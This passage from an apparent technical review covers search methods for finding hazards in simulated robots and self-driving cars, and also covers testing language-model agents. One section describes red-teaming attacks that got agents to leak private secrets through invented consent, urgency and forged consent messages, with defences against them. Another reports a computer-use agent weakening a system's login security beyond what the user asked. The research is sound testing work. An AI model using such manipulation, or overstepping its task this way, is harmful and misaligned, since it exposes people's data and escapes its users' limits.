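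In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) object to simulated pedestrians that learn to get hit, which an earlier research group had called "suicidal". They instead used a model of human perception and decision-making, and varied the car's distance at the start of each encounter. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the car and the pedestrian passed the same point less than 1.5 seconds apart, and found unsafe encounters for 8 of 100 simulated individuals.

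They then adjusted the car's braking distance using either these cases or an aggressive jaywalker who dashes into the road, freezes or turns back. Both adjustments kept the gap above 1.5 seconds in 100 test encounters with the human-like pedestrians. But the car adjusted for the jaywalker braked sharply in 38% of these encounters, compared with 17% for the car adjusted using the earlier cases. The jaywalker followed fixed rules instead of learning its behaviour, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. It is also a stronger argument against tuning a car on unrealistic pedestrians than against using them to look for hazards, since an engineer can watch a far-fetched collision and discard it.

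Industry has been slow to adopt simulated pedestrians trained by reinforcement learning. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing self-driving cars, thought a pedestrian trained with PPO would be useful for adding to their test scenarios, but were not using one.

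## Searching over whole behaviours with general optimisers

A general optimiser chooses the whole behaviour in advance, as a list of numbers, and receives a single score when the run is over, whereas tree search and reinforcement learning choose one action at a time. The simulator only has to accept the list, run to the end and return the score. Corso and colleagues therefore recommend optimisers when the state of the simulation is unavailable, either for technical reasons or because the simulator's owner keeps it private. If the state is available and helps to find failures, methods that use it may work better.

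The drawback is that the list grows with the length of the run. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition for falsification tools. In one of its test problems, the search controls a car's accelerator and brake for 100 seconds, and each control can change every five seconds, which makes 40 numbers. Even if each control could only be fully on or off, there would be 2⁴⁰ behaviours, or about 1.1 trillion, and another five seconds would multiply this by four. General optimisers are therefore best suited to behaviours that a few numbers can describe, such as a worker's walking speed or the moment at which a pedestrian steps into the road.

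### Nelder-Mead

The Nelder-Mead method moves a small group of behaviours towards higher scores. With two parameters, say walking speed and the place where the worker puts down a part, it starts by simulating three behaviours, which form a triangle when plotted on a graph. It then reflects the corner with the lowest score through the midpoint of the other two. If that corner is at 1.0 metres per second and 0.2 metres, and the midpoint is at 1.3 metres per second and 0.3 metres, the next run uses 1.6 metres per second and 0.4 metres.

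If the new point has the best score so far, the method tries a point further in the same direction. If the score is still poor, it tries a point closer in, and if that fails too, it shrinks the triangle towards the best corner. The method only compares scores, so it doesn't need their slope.

With *n* parameters, the method needs *n* + 1 corners, so the 40 numbers of the car problem would take 41 runs before the first move. The runs must mostly happen one after another, because each depends on the last. The method also climbs towards the nearest peak, which may be harmless. A "globalised" version restarts from new points when it gets stuck. Simulated annealing instead changes the current behaviour at random and sometimes accepts a lower score to escape such a peak. The competition tool ATheNA uses it with up to 1,500 iterations.

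### The two-stage robot search

Huck and colleagues used Nelder-Mead in the cell with the driverless vehicle. It can adjust the three parameters there, such as walking speed, but it can't choose among the 266 sequences that the workflow state machine allows, since there is no midpoint between "wait" and "pick up". The group therefore divided the search into two stages:

1. Exploration: simulate the sequences with the nominal parameters, beginning with those at the smallest error distance from the plan.
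2. Optimisation: take the sequence with the highest score and vary its parameters with Nelder-Mead until the score exceeds the threshold of 1.7, or for at most eight runs. Then go on to the sequence with the next highest score.

A sequence that exceeds the threshold in the first stage counts as hazardous and skips the second. Eight runs are few for the other sequences, because with three parameters the first four runs only set up the corners.

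The group called this version strict priority. In another version, probabilistic priority, the second stage drew sequences with probability proportional to their scores, so low-scoring sequences could also be drawn. The random baseline chose both the sequence and the parameters at random, but only from the 266 possible sequences. The cell had seeded flaws that allowed both the robot and the vehicle to hit the worker. Each method had ten test runs at each budget, and the two guided versions reserved 60% of the budget for exploration.

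| Method | Hazardous sequences found in 500 runs, mean (range) | Hazardous sequences found in 300 runs, mean (range) | Mean error distance of the hazards, 500 / 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 34.0 (30–38) | 16.9 (14–19) | 3.2 / 2.6 |
| Random sampling | 26.7 (24–29) | 17.2 (9–24) | 3.1 / 3.0 |
| Probabilistic priority | 23.7 (21–27) | 11.9 (10–16) | 3.0 / 2.7 |

With 500 runs, even the worst test run of strict priority found more hazardous sequences than the best test run of random sampling. With 300 runs, strict priority did slightly worse than random sampling, although its results varied less, and probabilistic priority did far worse. These 300-run rankings come from the paper's table, but its text says that probabilistic priority was the method slightly behind random sampling.

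Huck and colleagues don't explain why the advantage disappeared, but it may be because of how the search divides its budget. With a budget of 500 runs, 60 per cent is 300, which is enough to simulate all 266 sequences once and leave 234 runs for optimisation. With a budget of 300, 60 per cent is 180, so the search never tries the 86 sequences furthest from the plan. The remaining 120 runs are enough to give 15 sequences their full eight attempts. Many of the hazards seem to be among the 86 untried sequences, because the average error distance of the hazards found fell from 3.2 to 2.6 with the smaller budget.

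In 300 runs, random sampling repeats some sequences and so also covers about 180 different ones, but it draws them from all distances. In 500 runs it covers about 226, while the guided search covers all 266. On this reading, the guided search lost its lead because it favoured small errors. Whether that is a disadvantage depends on how much the engineers care about hazards that require several mistakes.

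The group noticed that probabilistic priority wasted runs on low-risk sequences, which is why it did poorly. With the three-case metric, 100 sequences in which the worker stays two metres from the moving robot get as many runs in total as 23 in which the worker comes within half a metre.

In a separate test, the group varied the share of a 266-run budget given to exploration. Strict priority worked best when exploration received 40% or 60%. With less, the search simulated too few sequences to identify those worth optimising. With 100%, it simulated every sequence once but could not adjust the speed or position in any of them. The group ran only three tests per setting and expects the best split to differ from cell to cell. No test found more than 38 hazardous sequences, but the total among the 266 is unknown without an exhaustive search.

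### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search works with a whole population of behaviours and combines the better ones. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, used it to test self-driving software. In their emergency braking scenario, a pedestrian crosses the road in front of a car, and three numbers can vary: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and how close the car is when the pedestrian starts walking. The search has five steps:

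1. Initial population: simulate 20 scenarios spread evenly over the permitted ranges.
2. Selection: compare scenarios from the population and choose those with better scores as parents.
3. Crossover: mix the numbers of two parents, for example the car's speed from one and the pedestrian's distance from the other.
4. Mutation: change some of the numbers slightly at random.
5. Survival: simulate the new scenarios, keep the best 20, and return to step 2.

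The group used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that can handle several scores at once, in this case the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed. A scenario gets the top rank if no other scenario is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The method doesn't add metres to metres per second, so it avoids the scale problem of robustness values.

The same steps work for sequences of actions. Corso and colleagues describe a version in which crossover joins parts of two sequences. In the cell with the driverless vehicle, this would need the state machine as a check. Take these two possible sequences:

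- walk, pick up, wait, walk, put down, wait
- wait, walk, wait, pick up, walk, put down

If the search swaps the second halves of two action sequences, both new sequences can be impossible. For example, a worker might pick up a part they are already holding in one sequence and put down a part they never picked up in the other.

Evolutionary search doesn't need more runs to get started when the number of parameters grows, and all the scenarios in a generation can run in parallel. Corso and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution but has worked in very large search spaces, such as tests of collision avoidance with several aircraft. However, the population can converge on one kind of failure. In *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), an evolutionary search that used distance as its score kept returning to the same near-collision and found 5 types of collision, while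 a method that varied the kind of conflict between vehicles found 11.

### Evolutionary search with two simulators

Sorokin and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed in a slow, detailed simulator by pairing it with a simplified one that was between 1.8 and 4 times as fast. They trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether both simulators would agree on pass or fail. The search used the simplified simulator when the classifier was confident that they would agree, and the detailed one otherwise.

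They compared this with three other versions of the same evolutionary search. Two used only one simulator. The third used a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts a scenario's score, and skipped the simulation when the prediction was a clear pass or failure. The table shows the mean number of failures over six searches, counting only failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator.

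| Scenario and search time | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate model | Classifier and both simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 3 hours | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Another car cuts in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Lane change on a motorway, 6 hours | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The version with the classifier found the most failures in all three scenarios, and the differences were statistically significant. The surrogate model more than doubled the number of failures found in two scenarios, but it did worse than the detailed simulator alone in the third, where another car cut in.

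A test by Sorokin and colleagues suggests that most of the gain comes from using two simulators, though they attribute it to the classifier. In the first two scenarios, which used the same driving software, the full method found only 17% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random instead of using the classifier. In the third, it found 22% more. By these figures, the random version would still find around twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone.

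Training the classifier also takes time. For the braking scenario, the group spent 7.4 hours running scenarios in both simulators to train it, then used it for six searches of three hours each. Including training, finding each failure took 62 seconds of computing time. With only one search, it would have taken about 152 seconds, compared with 142 for the detailed simulator alone, which needs no training. The classifier therefore saves time only when engineers search the same scenario repeatedly, for example after each change to the software. It also makes mistakes. In a sample of braking scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

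All the versions in this study used evolutionary search, so the study doesn't show how much evolution itself helped. *SafePlanner* (2026), which tests the planning part of a self-driving system, includes a random baseline. In seven hours, the guided method found 10 different bugs and random inputs exposed 4, none after the third hour. The method still found 7 without its genetic algorithm, so the rest of its advantage over random inputs seems to come from how it generated and scored scenarios.

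### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution for each parameter and moves it towards the behaviours that scored best. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of behaviours from the current distributions and simulate them.
2. Keep the best few, called the elite.
3. Set the mean and standard deviation of each parameter to those of the elite, and draw the next batch from there.

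Suppose the walking speed has a mean of 1.2 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.4. The five best runs of the first batch have speeds of 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8. The next batch has a mean of 1.64 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so nearly all its workers walk fast.

The method comes from rare-event estimation. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses it to find a good distribution *q* for importance sampling. Almost no runs fail at first, so the program starts with a more lenient threshold and tightens it each round. To find a hazard, one can leave out the probabilities and keep the highest-scoring runs.

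Like evolutionary search, the method can simulate each batch in parallel. It scales well when it treats the parameters as independent, because each one adds only a mean and a standard deviation. But some hazards depend on a combination, such as a fast worker who also starts late. A normal distribution that represents every pairwise relationship needs 9 numbers for 3 parameters and 230 for 20, and a handful of elite runs can't determine that many. A single normal distribution is also a poor fit for two separate hazards. If a cell had a gap on each side of the sensor mat, the average of the best paths would lead straight across the mat, which would stop the robot.

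Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, compared cross-entropy search with random sampling on simulated humanoid robots. The search had only three parameters, the coordinates of a point for the robot to visit on the way to its target. A case counted as critical if the robot collided with something or got stuck. Over 35 scenarios with 125 trials each, cross-entropy search found 3,277 critical cases and random sampling found 1,760.

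The scenario count may be wrong, because the results table lists 40 scenarios and its percentages also fit 40. The ratio between the methods is 1.86 either way, so the table does not support the claim in the paper's abstract of three times as many. More importantly, random sampling also found at least one critical case in every scenario, so it would have been good enough for falsification. The group had selected scenarios that they already knew contained a critical case.

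The extra cases may also be very similar to each other. In one scenario that Bao and colleagues examined more closely, the search quickly settled on the space between two obstacles and found 21 critical points there. The cross-entropy search found slightly fewer cases, 3,006, when it started near obstacles, which the group had expected to help, and it missed two scenarios altogether.

### Bayesian optimisation

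Bayesian optimisation puts more computation into choosing each run, which is worthwhile if a simulation takes minutes or hours. It fits a surrogate model to all the results so far and uses its predictions to decide what to simulate next. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a program that steers a car past a slower vehicle on a two-lane road. The search varied the speeds of both vehicles and the initial distance between them. It began with 15 scenarios spread over the permitted ranges and then chose the others one by one.

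The surrogate model was a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. It measures the similarity of two scenarios *x* and *x*′ by

exp( −½ × Σ ((*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) / *ℓ*ᵢ)² )

where the length scale *ℓ*ᵢ says how quickly the score changes with parameter *i*. If the length scale for speed is 5 metres per second, two scenarios that differ only by 2.5 metres per second have a similarity of 0.88, and two that differ by 15 have a similarity of 0.01. For any untested scenario, the model predicts a score and a standard deviation, which is large if no similar scenario has been simulated yet.

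A rule called the acquisition function then picks the next scenario. One such rule, probability of improvement, picks the scenario most likely to beat the best score so far. Suppose the car has drifted at most 3.0 metres sideways so far, and leaves the road at 3.5. For scenario A the model predicts 3.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, and for scenario B 2.5 metres with a standard deviation of 1.0. A has an 84% chance of beating 3.0 and B only 31%, so the rule picks A. But A has practically no chance of reaching 3.5, while B has a 16% chance. The other rule in the study, Thompson sampling, draws a random curve that fits the results so far and picks the scenario where this curve is highest. It picks uncertain scenarios like B more often than probability of improvement does.

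The planner could fail in two ways. The car could leave the road, or the planner could find no valid path from the start. The group repeated each search ten times, with up to 150 runs each time. With sideways movement as the score, probability of improvement missed one kind of failure in five of the ten searches, because it stayed close to the first failures it found. Thompson sampling found both kinds every time, usually in fewer than 100 runs.

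Awasthi and colleagues compare this with the 1,331 runs of a complete grid, but a grid is a weak baseline. In their grid, 52 scenarios failed in one way and 56 in the other, or about 4% each, so random sampling would need about 37 runs on average to find both kinds of failure. With six parameters, the grid had 19,800 scenarios, and random sampling would need about 28 runs. One of the Bayesian searches took 472 because its score measured only sideways movement and did not guide it towards the other kind of failure. Alternating between two scores from one run to the next made the search much more reliable. The study shows that Bayesian optimisation can avoid the need to run a full grid, but gives little reason to prefer it to random sampling for this planner, whose failures are common.

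Engineers have long considered Bayesian optimisation unsuitable for problems with many parameters. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that simple versions can do worse than random search with more than 10 parameters, and that problems with 20 or more can be difficult. With so many parameters, almost every untested point is far from all the tested ones, so the model has little information for predicting its score. Recent versions handle more than 6,000 parameters by assuming a smoother relationship between parameters and score as the number of parameters grows. Doumont and colleagues went further by mapping the parameters onto a sphere and then assuming a linear relationship. Without the mapping, a linear model always picks scenarios at the edge of the permitted ranges. Their method matched or exceeded the best existing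 methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 parameters.

The linear model also reduces computing time. The time to fit an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take a thousand times as long. This hardly matters for a few hundred simulations but becomes a serious obstacle with 20,000. The time to fit the linear model grows only in proportion to the number of runs.

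These results come from tasks such as designing molecules, where a slightly better solution is useful. In a hazard search, the score can jump when the robot touches the worker or a sensor triggers a stop, and a smooth model may miss a narrow gap beside a mat. Corso and colleagues describe a method for handling such local detail that uses one model for the whole space and separate models for promising regions, and moves to another region when the current one stops improving.

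## Language models that propose or act out behaviours

The searches described so far can only combine actions and parameters that an engineer has listed in advance. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can instead write a behaviour from a description in ordinary words. Researchers have used language models to write test scenarios, to revise them after each simulation, and to play people whose behaviour is mostly conversation.

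### Scenarios from a written description

In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a warehouse robot made by PAL Robotics. They gave GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, a labelled map of a simulated warehouse, the robot's route and a requirement that the scene should make the robot violate, such as keeping a safe distance from people. The model described a scene with two workers, gave each a task, and turned the tasks into points on the map for the workers to walk to. This saved the engineers from listing the possible work steps, though they still had to label the map and check the model's description of the warehouse for mistakes.

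After each simulation, the model received the positions of the robot and the workers and revised the workers' paths, up to four times per scene. Compared with a version that received no results, this made the robot run into people more often on all five routes, on one route 3.7 times on average instead of 0.2. But the movements in the simulator varied less from scene to scene, even though the written descriptions varied more, so two scenes with quite different descriptions can be almost the same test.

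The survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers systems that turn written descriptions of dangerous traffic into scripts for the CARLA simulator, and others that reconstruct real crashes from accident reports. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues asked ChatGPT to add missing states and actions to simple models of a robot's task. This could help when a behaviour space leaves out a dangerous action. ChatGPT made many suggestions but was poor at turning them into usable changes, so one of the researchers narrowed them down to between two and five at a time.

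The scenarios also depend heavily on what the prompt contains. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one language model wrote obstacle layouts for a mobile robot and a second criticised them. When the researchers left the description of the robot out of the prompt, the first model put obstacles where the robot starts.

The comparison between the full method and random layouts used 512 layouts per method and ran each layout 50 times, because the robot's controller chooses its actions partly at random. The robot completed its task in about 80% of the runs with random layouts, and less often with the language model's layouts. Judging by the robot's typical reward, most of the language model's layouts were easier than the random ones, but more of them than of the random ones were extremely hard. This suits a hazard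 search, since the easy layouts only use up simulation time.

### From a prompt to a collision and back

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used two language models to make other cars collide with a simulated self-driving car. A small model, the "student", writes the scenarios, and a more capable one, the "teacher", gives advice when progress stalls. Each round has five steps:

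1. Prompt: the student receives the results of the last ten runs and the permitted speeds and positions. The prompt asks for early collisions that the tested car could have avoided, and for scenarios that differ from earlier ones.
2. Scenario: the student writes ten scenarios. Each one gives two other cars a speed and a position relative to the tested car for six periods of ten seconds. "Front left at 32 miles per hour" followed by "directly ahead at 32 miles per hour", for example, makes a car cut in.
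3. Check: an ordinary program corrects speeds outside the permitted range and discards scenarios in the wrong format.
4. Simulation: CARLA runs each scenario until a collision occurs or 60 seconds have passed.
5. Feedback: the program checks whether the collision rate and the time to collision have both reached their targets or improved. If not, the teacher writes a line of advice for the next round, such as moving one car in front while the other blocks the escape to the side.

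There are eight possible positions, so the two cars have 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible sequences of positions, without counting differences in speed. Each search tried at most 450 scenarios. Ghazal and colleagues compared this search method with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid of positions, running ten searches with each method at each of two speeds.

| | Language models, 60 mph | Genetic algorithm, 60 mph | Language models, 48 mph | Genetic algorithm, 48 mph |
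|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 91.1% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 80.5% |
| Mean time to collision | 17.4 s | 22.4 s | 19.2 s | 25.0 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 128 | 162 | 145 | 197 |
| Collisions labelled avoidable | 39.8% | 30.9% | 80.3% | 30.8% |

The language models caused collisions in more of their runs, but the genetic algorithm caused more per simulated hour. The hourly figures are inconsistent with the collision rates and times. If 77.7% of the genetic algorithm's runs end in a collision after 22.4 seconds on average and the rest last the full 60 seconds, it should cause about 91 collisions per hour, not 162. The same calculation gives about 155 for the language models instead of 128, which would reverse the ranking.

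The program labelled a collision avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the tested car had five metres of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. This is a rough way to discard crashes that no driving software could prevent. At the higher speed, the share of avoidable collisions varied so much between searches that the language models' lead is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the teacher helped. At the higher speed, scenarios written with its advice made up 78% of the total and 77% of the collisions. They ended in a collision slightly less often than those written without advice (90.8% against 92.6%), but this comparison is biased against the teacher because the program used its advice when the search was going badly.

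Collisions were so common that either method would usually find its first one within a run or two. CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the tested car in this comparison, and the study had no random baseline. The results therefore show that language models can steer a search about as well as a genetic algorithm in an easy problem. They do not show whether language models find rare hazards that other methods miss, or are worth the extra computation, which Ghazal and colleagues did not report.

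A language model can also start from a failure that another method has found. In *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the model varies the vehicles, route and weather of a failed driving test, and fixed rules turn its proposals into scenarios. The new tests are meant to reveal the same underlying fault. The method increased the share that did so by 6.7 percentage points under a strict definition, which could be due to chance, and by 10.6 points under a looser one, which probably is not.

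### Hazards that exist only as text

Some researchers use language models to list hazards without simulating them. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for household robots that take instructions in ordinary language. It starts with 48 short "seed" scenarios, such as a robot delivering hot soup while a child is playing. A program picks out the important words and looks up their physical properties in a collection of rules written by experts. For "child", these include sudden sideways movement, and for "delivery", the need to keep the load steady. A language model then works out how up to three such factors could combine to cause harm.

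In the soup example, the child runs in front of the robot, the robot brakes hard to avoid a collision, and the braking spills the soup, which scalds the child. The method expanded the 48 seeds into 365 hazard scenarios of this kind and used them to write safety requirements, such as a limit on how hard the robot may brake while carrying hot liquids.

Chen and colleagues compared ARGOS with a plain prompt and with one that told the model to reason through the physics step by step. Three people scored 108 of the scenarios from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. ARGOS averaged 7.26 for uncovering rare or hidden risks, compared with 6.43 for the plain prompt and 5.29 for the step-by-step prompt. If each method supplied a third of the scenarios, ARGOS's lead over the step-by-step prompt is clear, but its lead over the plain prompt could be due to chance.

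A language model scored the same scenarios about 1.5 points higher than the people did. On rare risks, it also scored the step-by-step prompt higher, whereas the people preferred the plain one. The reviewers called some of the step-by-step answers "correct nonsense". One repeated the risk of slipping six times in different words.

Nobody ran the 365 scenarios in a simulator, so the scores measure how plausible and useful the scenarios seemed to readers. Whether the soup spills depends on the robot's speed, its braking and how full the bowl is. Each scenario is a candidate behaviour *b* for the search, and only running *M*(*s*₀, *b*) can show whether it leads to an unsafe state in the model.

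Engineers could still use a list of this kind to identify unsafe states that a search would miss, and add them to the safety specification before they start searching. The specifications for the Karlsruhe cells covered only collisions, so a search using them would count the case of the scalded child as safe as long as the robot stopped in time.

### Language-model agents as the system under test

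A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as sending an email or changing a booking. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) searched for ways to make such agents reveal private information. The system under test was an agent that knew a secret about somebody. The testing agent, also a language-model agent, tried to obtain the secret through simulated versions of Gmail, Messenger and similar applications.

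The behaviour space was all possible written instructions for the testing agent. An instruction works like a policy in reinforcement learning, because the testing agent can adapt its messages to the replies it receives. The score was 100% if the agent under test leaked the whole secret in its first action, less if it leaked the secret later, and zero if it never did.

Unlike the distance between a worker and a robot arm, a score of zero does not show how close an attack came to succeeding. The search therefore gives another language model the transcripts of earlier conversations, which it uses to write the next instruction. In each of ten rounds, Zhang and Yang tried 30 instructions once each and repeated the best one ten times, for a total of 400 conversations per scenario.

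In five scenarios, simply asking for the secret gave an average score of 3.4%. The search raised this to 76% with instructions to invent the person's consent and claim that the matter was urgent. Zhang and Yang then used a similar search to improve the defence. A rule to confirm consent with the person reduced the score to 2.5%, but a new attack that sent a fake message of consent in the person's name raised it to 42.2%. A further rule to verify the sender's identity reduced it to 7.1%. This resembles the procedure in ISO 12100, where engineers repeat the hazard analysis after adding a protective measure.

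*AdaT2* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer service agents for an airline, a shop, a bank and a telephone company. A language model playing a customer first held 24 exploratory conversations with each agent. The program used the replies to extract rules that the agent seemed to follow, such as that all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class. It wrote each test by combining a rule with an instruction for changing the conversation, such as leaving out a required detail. In one experiment, 126 rules and 91 instructions gave 11,466 combinations, of which the program could try only 400. Much like tree search, it favoured instructions that had worked well before or that it had rarely tried.

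To evaluate the method, the group seeded flaws by changing one rule at a time in the agents' policies. The tests revealed all eight flaws in the airline agent and four of eight in the shop's agent. An earlier method, AgentEval, revealed five and two respectively, but used fewer than a third as many tests.

### Deciding whether an agent has failed

These searches have counterparts to the testing agent, behaviour space and score, but a language-model agent can respond differently to the same message, so the assumption of determinism fails. A search that tries most attacks only once, as Zhang and Yang's did, can therefore miss an attack that works only some of the time. Repeating the best attacks prevents the search from choosing one that succeeded by luck, but it does not recover attacks that the search has already discarded.

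The unsafe set can also be unclear. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded harmless instructions until agents that operate a computer did something damaging. In one case, a user asked for an account with limited access, and the agent weakened the whole system's login security, which the instruction had not forbidden. They count such actions as unsafe because they depart from what the user wanted, which a person or another language model has to infer.

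Better records and more specific rules can reduce the problem. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), the simulated tools record whether the agent changed something or used a forbidden tool, so the judge does not have to rely on the conversation alone. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) uses the protective measures in ISO 10218-2 to derive five testable rules for a language model that directs a humanoid robot.

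A language model's reliability as a judge depends on the question. In the privacy study, the model only had to decide whether an action contained the secret, and it agreed with people on 98.5% of 200 actions. Lin and colleagues used one to decide whether a test was valid, which requires understanding the agent's whole policy. It agreed with a human expert on 85% of 60 tests, while two other language models agreed on only 65% and 67%.

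A failed test could mean a fault in the agent, a mistake in the test or an error by the judge. The search therefore favoured instructions whose tests the agent passed, because those tests were more often valid. A hazard search normally favours failures. Of the 1,176 tests the method wrote for the four original agents, 12 led to a failure that the expert confirmed as a real fault.

Simulated people are another source of error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* that people played by language models still differ considerably from real ones. But a lack of realism matters less for messages than for movements, because a real attacker can send any message that a simulated one can. When Zhang and Yang tried the fake consent message on a newer agent with a real Outlook account, it worked in three of five attempts.

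## Finding many different hazards and deciding when to stop

A search that follows a risk score tends to return to the first serious collision it finds, because small variations of that collision also score well. Fifty collisions in the gap beside the sensor mat are still one hazard, and finding them uses simulation runs that might have revealed another.

Huck and colleagues checked for this in their tests of the mobile robot, where a simulated worker learned to cause collisions. They sorted the collisions by direction, speed and what was controlling the robot at the time. This gave nine possible types when the robot had a laser scanner and eight when it didn't. Every method found all eight without the scanner. Across the six settings with a scanner, the policy trained on the maximum reward found a total of 38 types out of a possible 54, the one trained on the accumulated reward found 37,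 and random sampling found 35. The maximum-reward policy found more types than random sampling in four of these settings and fewer in one, which could easily be chance.

Huck and colleagues argue that the policies' many extra collisions are still somewhat useful, because a type of collision that occurs many times is harder to miss. Collision types are only a rough substitute for hazards. One gap between two scanner areas could let the robot hit a worker from two directions, which would count as two types, and two separate flaws could produce the same type.

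Engineers can also fix the flaw in the model and search again. This works well if a search takes minutes, but a single test run in the mobile robot study took about 20 hours or more. Knowing several hazards at once also makes it easier to choose one protective measure that removes them all.

### Rewarding failures that differ from earlier ones

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, gave the search a bonus for each failure that depended on how much it differed from earlier ones. To compare two paths, their program divides each into *n* segments, finds the centre of every segment, and averages the distances between corresponding centres:

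*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*c*ᵢ − *c*′ᵢ|

If two paths have two segments each, and the first segments coincide while the centres of the second segments are three metres apart, *D* is 1.5 metres. The bonus is proportional to the average *D* between the new failure and the best ones so far. Because every path has the same number of segments, *D* can be zero between a path walked quickly and the same path walked slowly. This measure would therefore not reward a search for finding a hazard that depends on speed.

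The group tested the bonus on two simulated cars, one behind the other, approaching a crossing that two pedestrians enter from opposite sides. A tree search returned 25 failures with each reward.

| Failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian causes it, typically by walking up to a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| The front car brakes too little and gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
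| The rear car gets too close to the front car | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two kinds of failure that it had missed with the original reward, and both suggest faults in how the cars drive. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2019) reports a similar improvement, also with tree search at a pedestrian crossing. But a better safety specification would have solved much of the problem in the first experiment. Huck's group did not count a worker walking into a stationary robot as unsafe, and a similar rule for the cars would have excluded most of the uninteresting failures.

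Corso, Du and colleagues tried something similar in a separate test with one car. They changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken a published set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for a large enough part of the run. With the original reward, the car was blameless in most collisions. With the new one, it had broken the rules in all of them, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

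### Keeping an archive of different scenarios

Quality-diversity search stores the best scenario of each kind, so a high-scoring scenario of one kind cannot displace a lower-scoring one of another. The engineer chooses a few measures on which the scenarios should differ and divides the range of each into intervals. This forms a grid in which each combination of intervals is one kind of scenario. In the mat cell, one measure could be the side from which the worker approaches. The harmless collisions on the right, which misled the tree search, would then compete only with other runs on the right.

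Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used an algorithm called MAP-Elites to test a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot guesses which bottle on a table the person wants and helps to reach it. The search varied the positions of the bottles and five sideways errors in the person's path, and the score was the time until the robot reached the right bottle, up to ten seconds. The algorithm works as follows:

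1. Simulate 100 random scenarios and put each into the cell that matches its measures.
2. Pick a stored scenario at random and change its numbers slightly.
3. Simulate the new scenario and find its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or holds a scenario with a lower score, and return to step 2.

The table shows the share of cells that each method filled in 10,000 runs. CMA-ES is an evolutionary optimiser that looks for the single highest score.

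| Measures | MAP-Elites | Random sampling | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two bottles, how rationally the person steers | 62.8% | 22.3% | 24.8% |
| Distance between two bottles, total error in the path | 63.0% | 48.4% | 38.9% |
| Distance to the nearest of two other bottles, total error in the path | 57.4% | 41.9% | 34.5% |

Random sampling fills few cells because randomly chosen parameters do not produce evenly spread measures. Each of the five errors lies between −5 and 5 centimetres, and the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Random errors usually give a total of around 6.5 centimetres. A total below 1 centimetre occurs only about once in 19,000 runs, because all five errors have to be small at once.

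The most useful finding came from these rare scenarios. When one bottle stood closely behind the other and the person steered almost perfectly towards the one at the back, the robot stopped at the front one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to a formula in the robot's program that made it too confident that the person wanted whichever bottle was near. The robot also stayed stuck partly because the simulated person pushed the joystick only gently at that point. A real user could have freed it by pushing harder.

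Many filled cells contain scenarios in which the robot did well, so a filled cell is not necessarily a failure. The comparison also favours MAP-Elites, because CMA-ES does not try to fill cells. The method's main weakness is that someone has to choose the measures in advance. Here, neither measure described whether the bottles stood in a line, so the researchers noticed the pattern only when they replayed the runs. They suggest adding such a pattern as a new measure and searching again.

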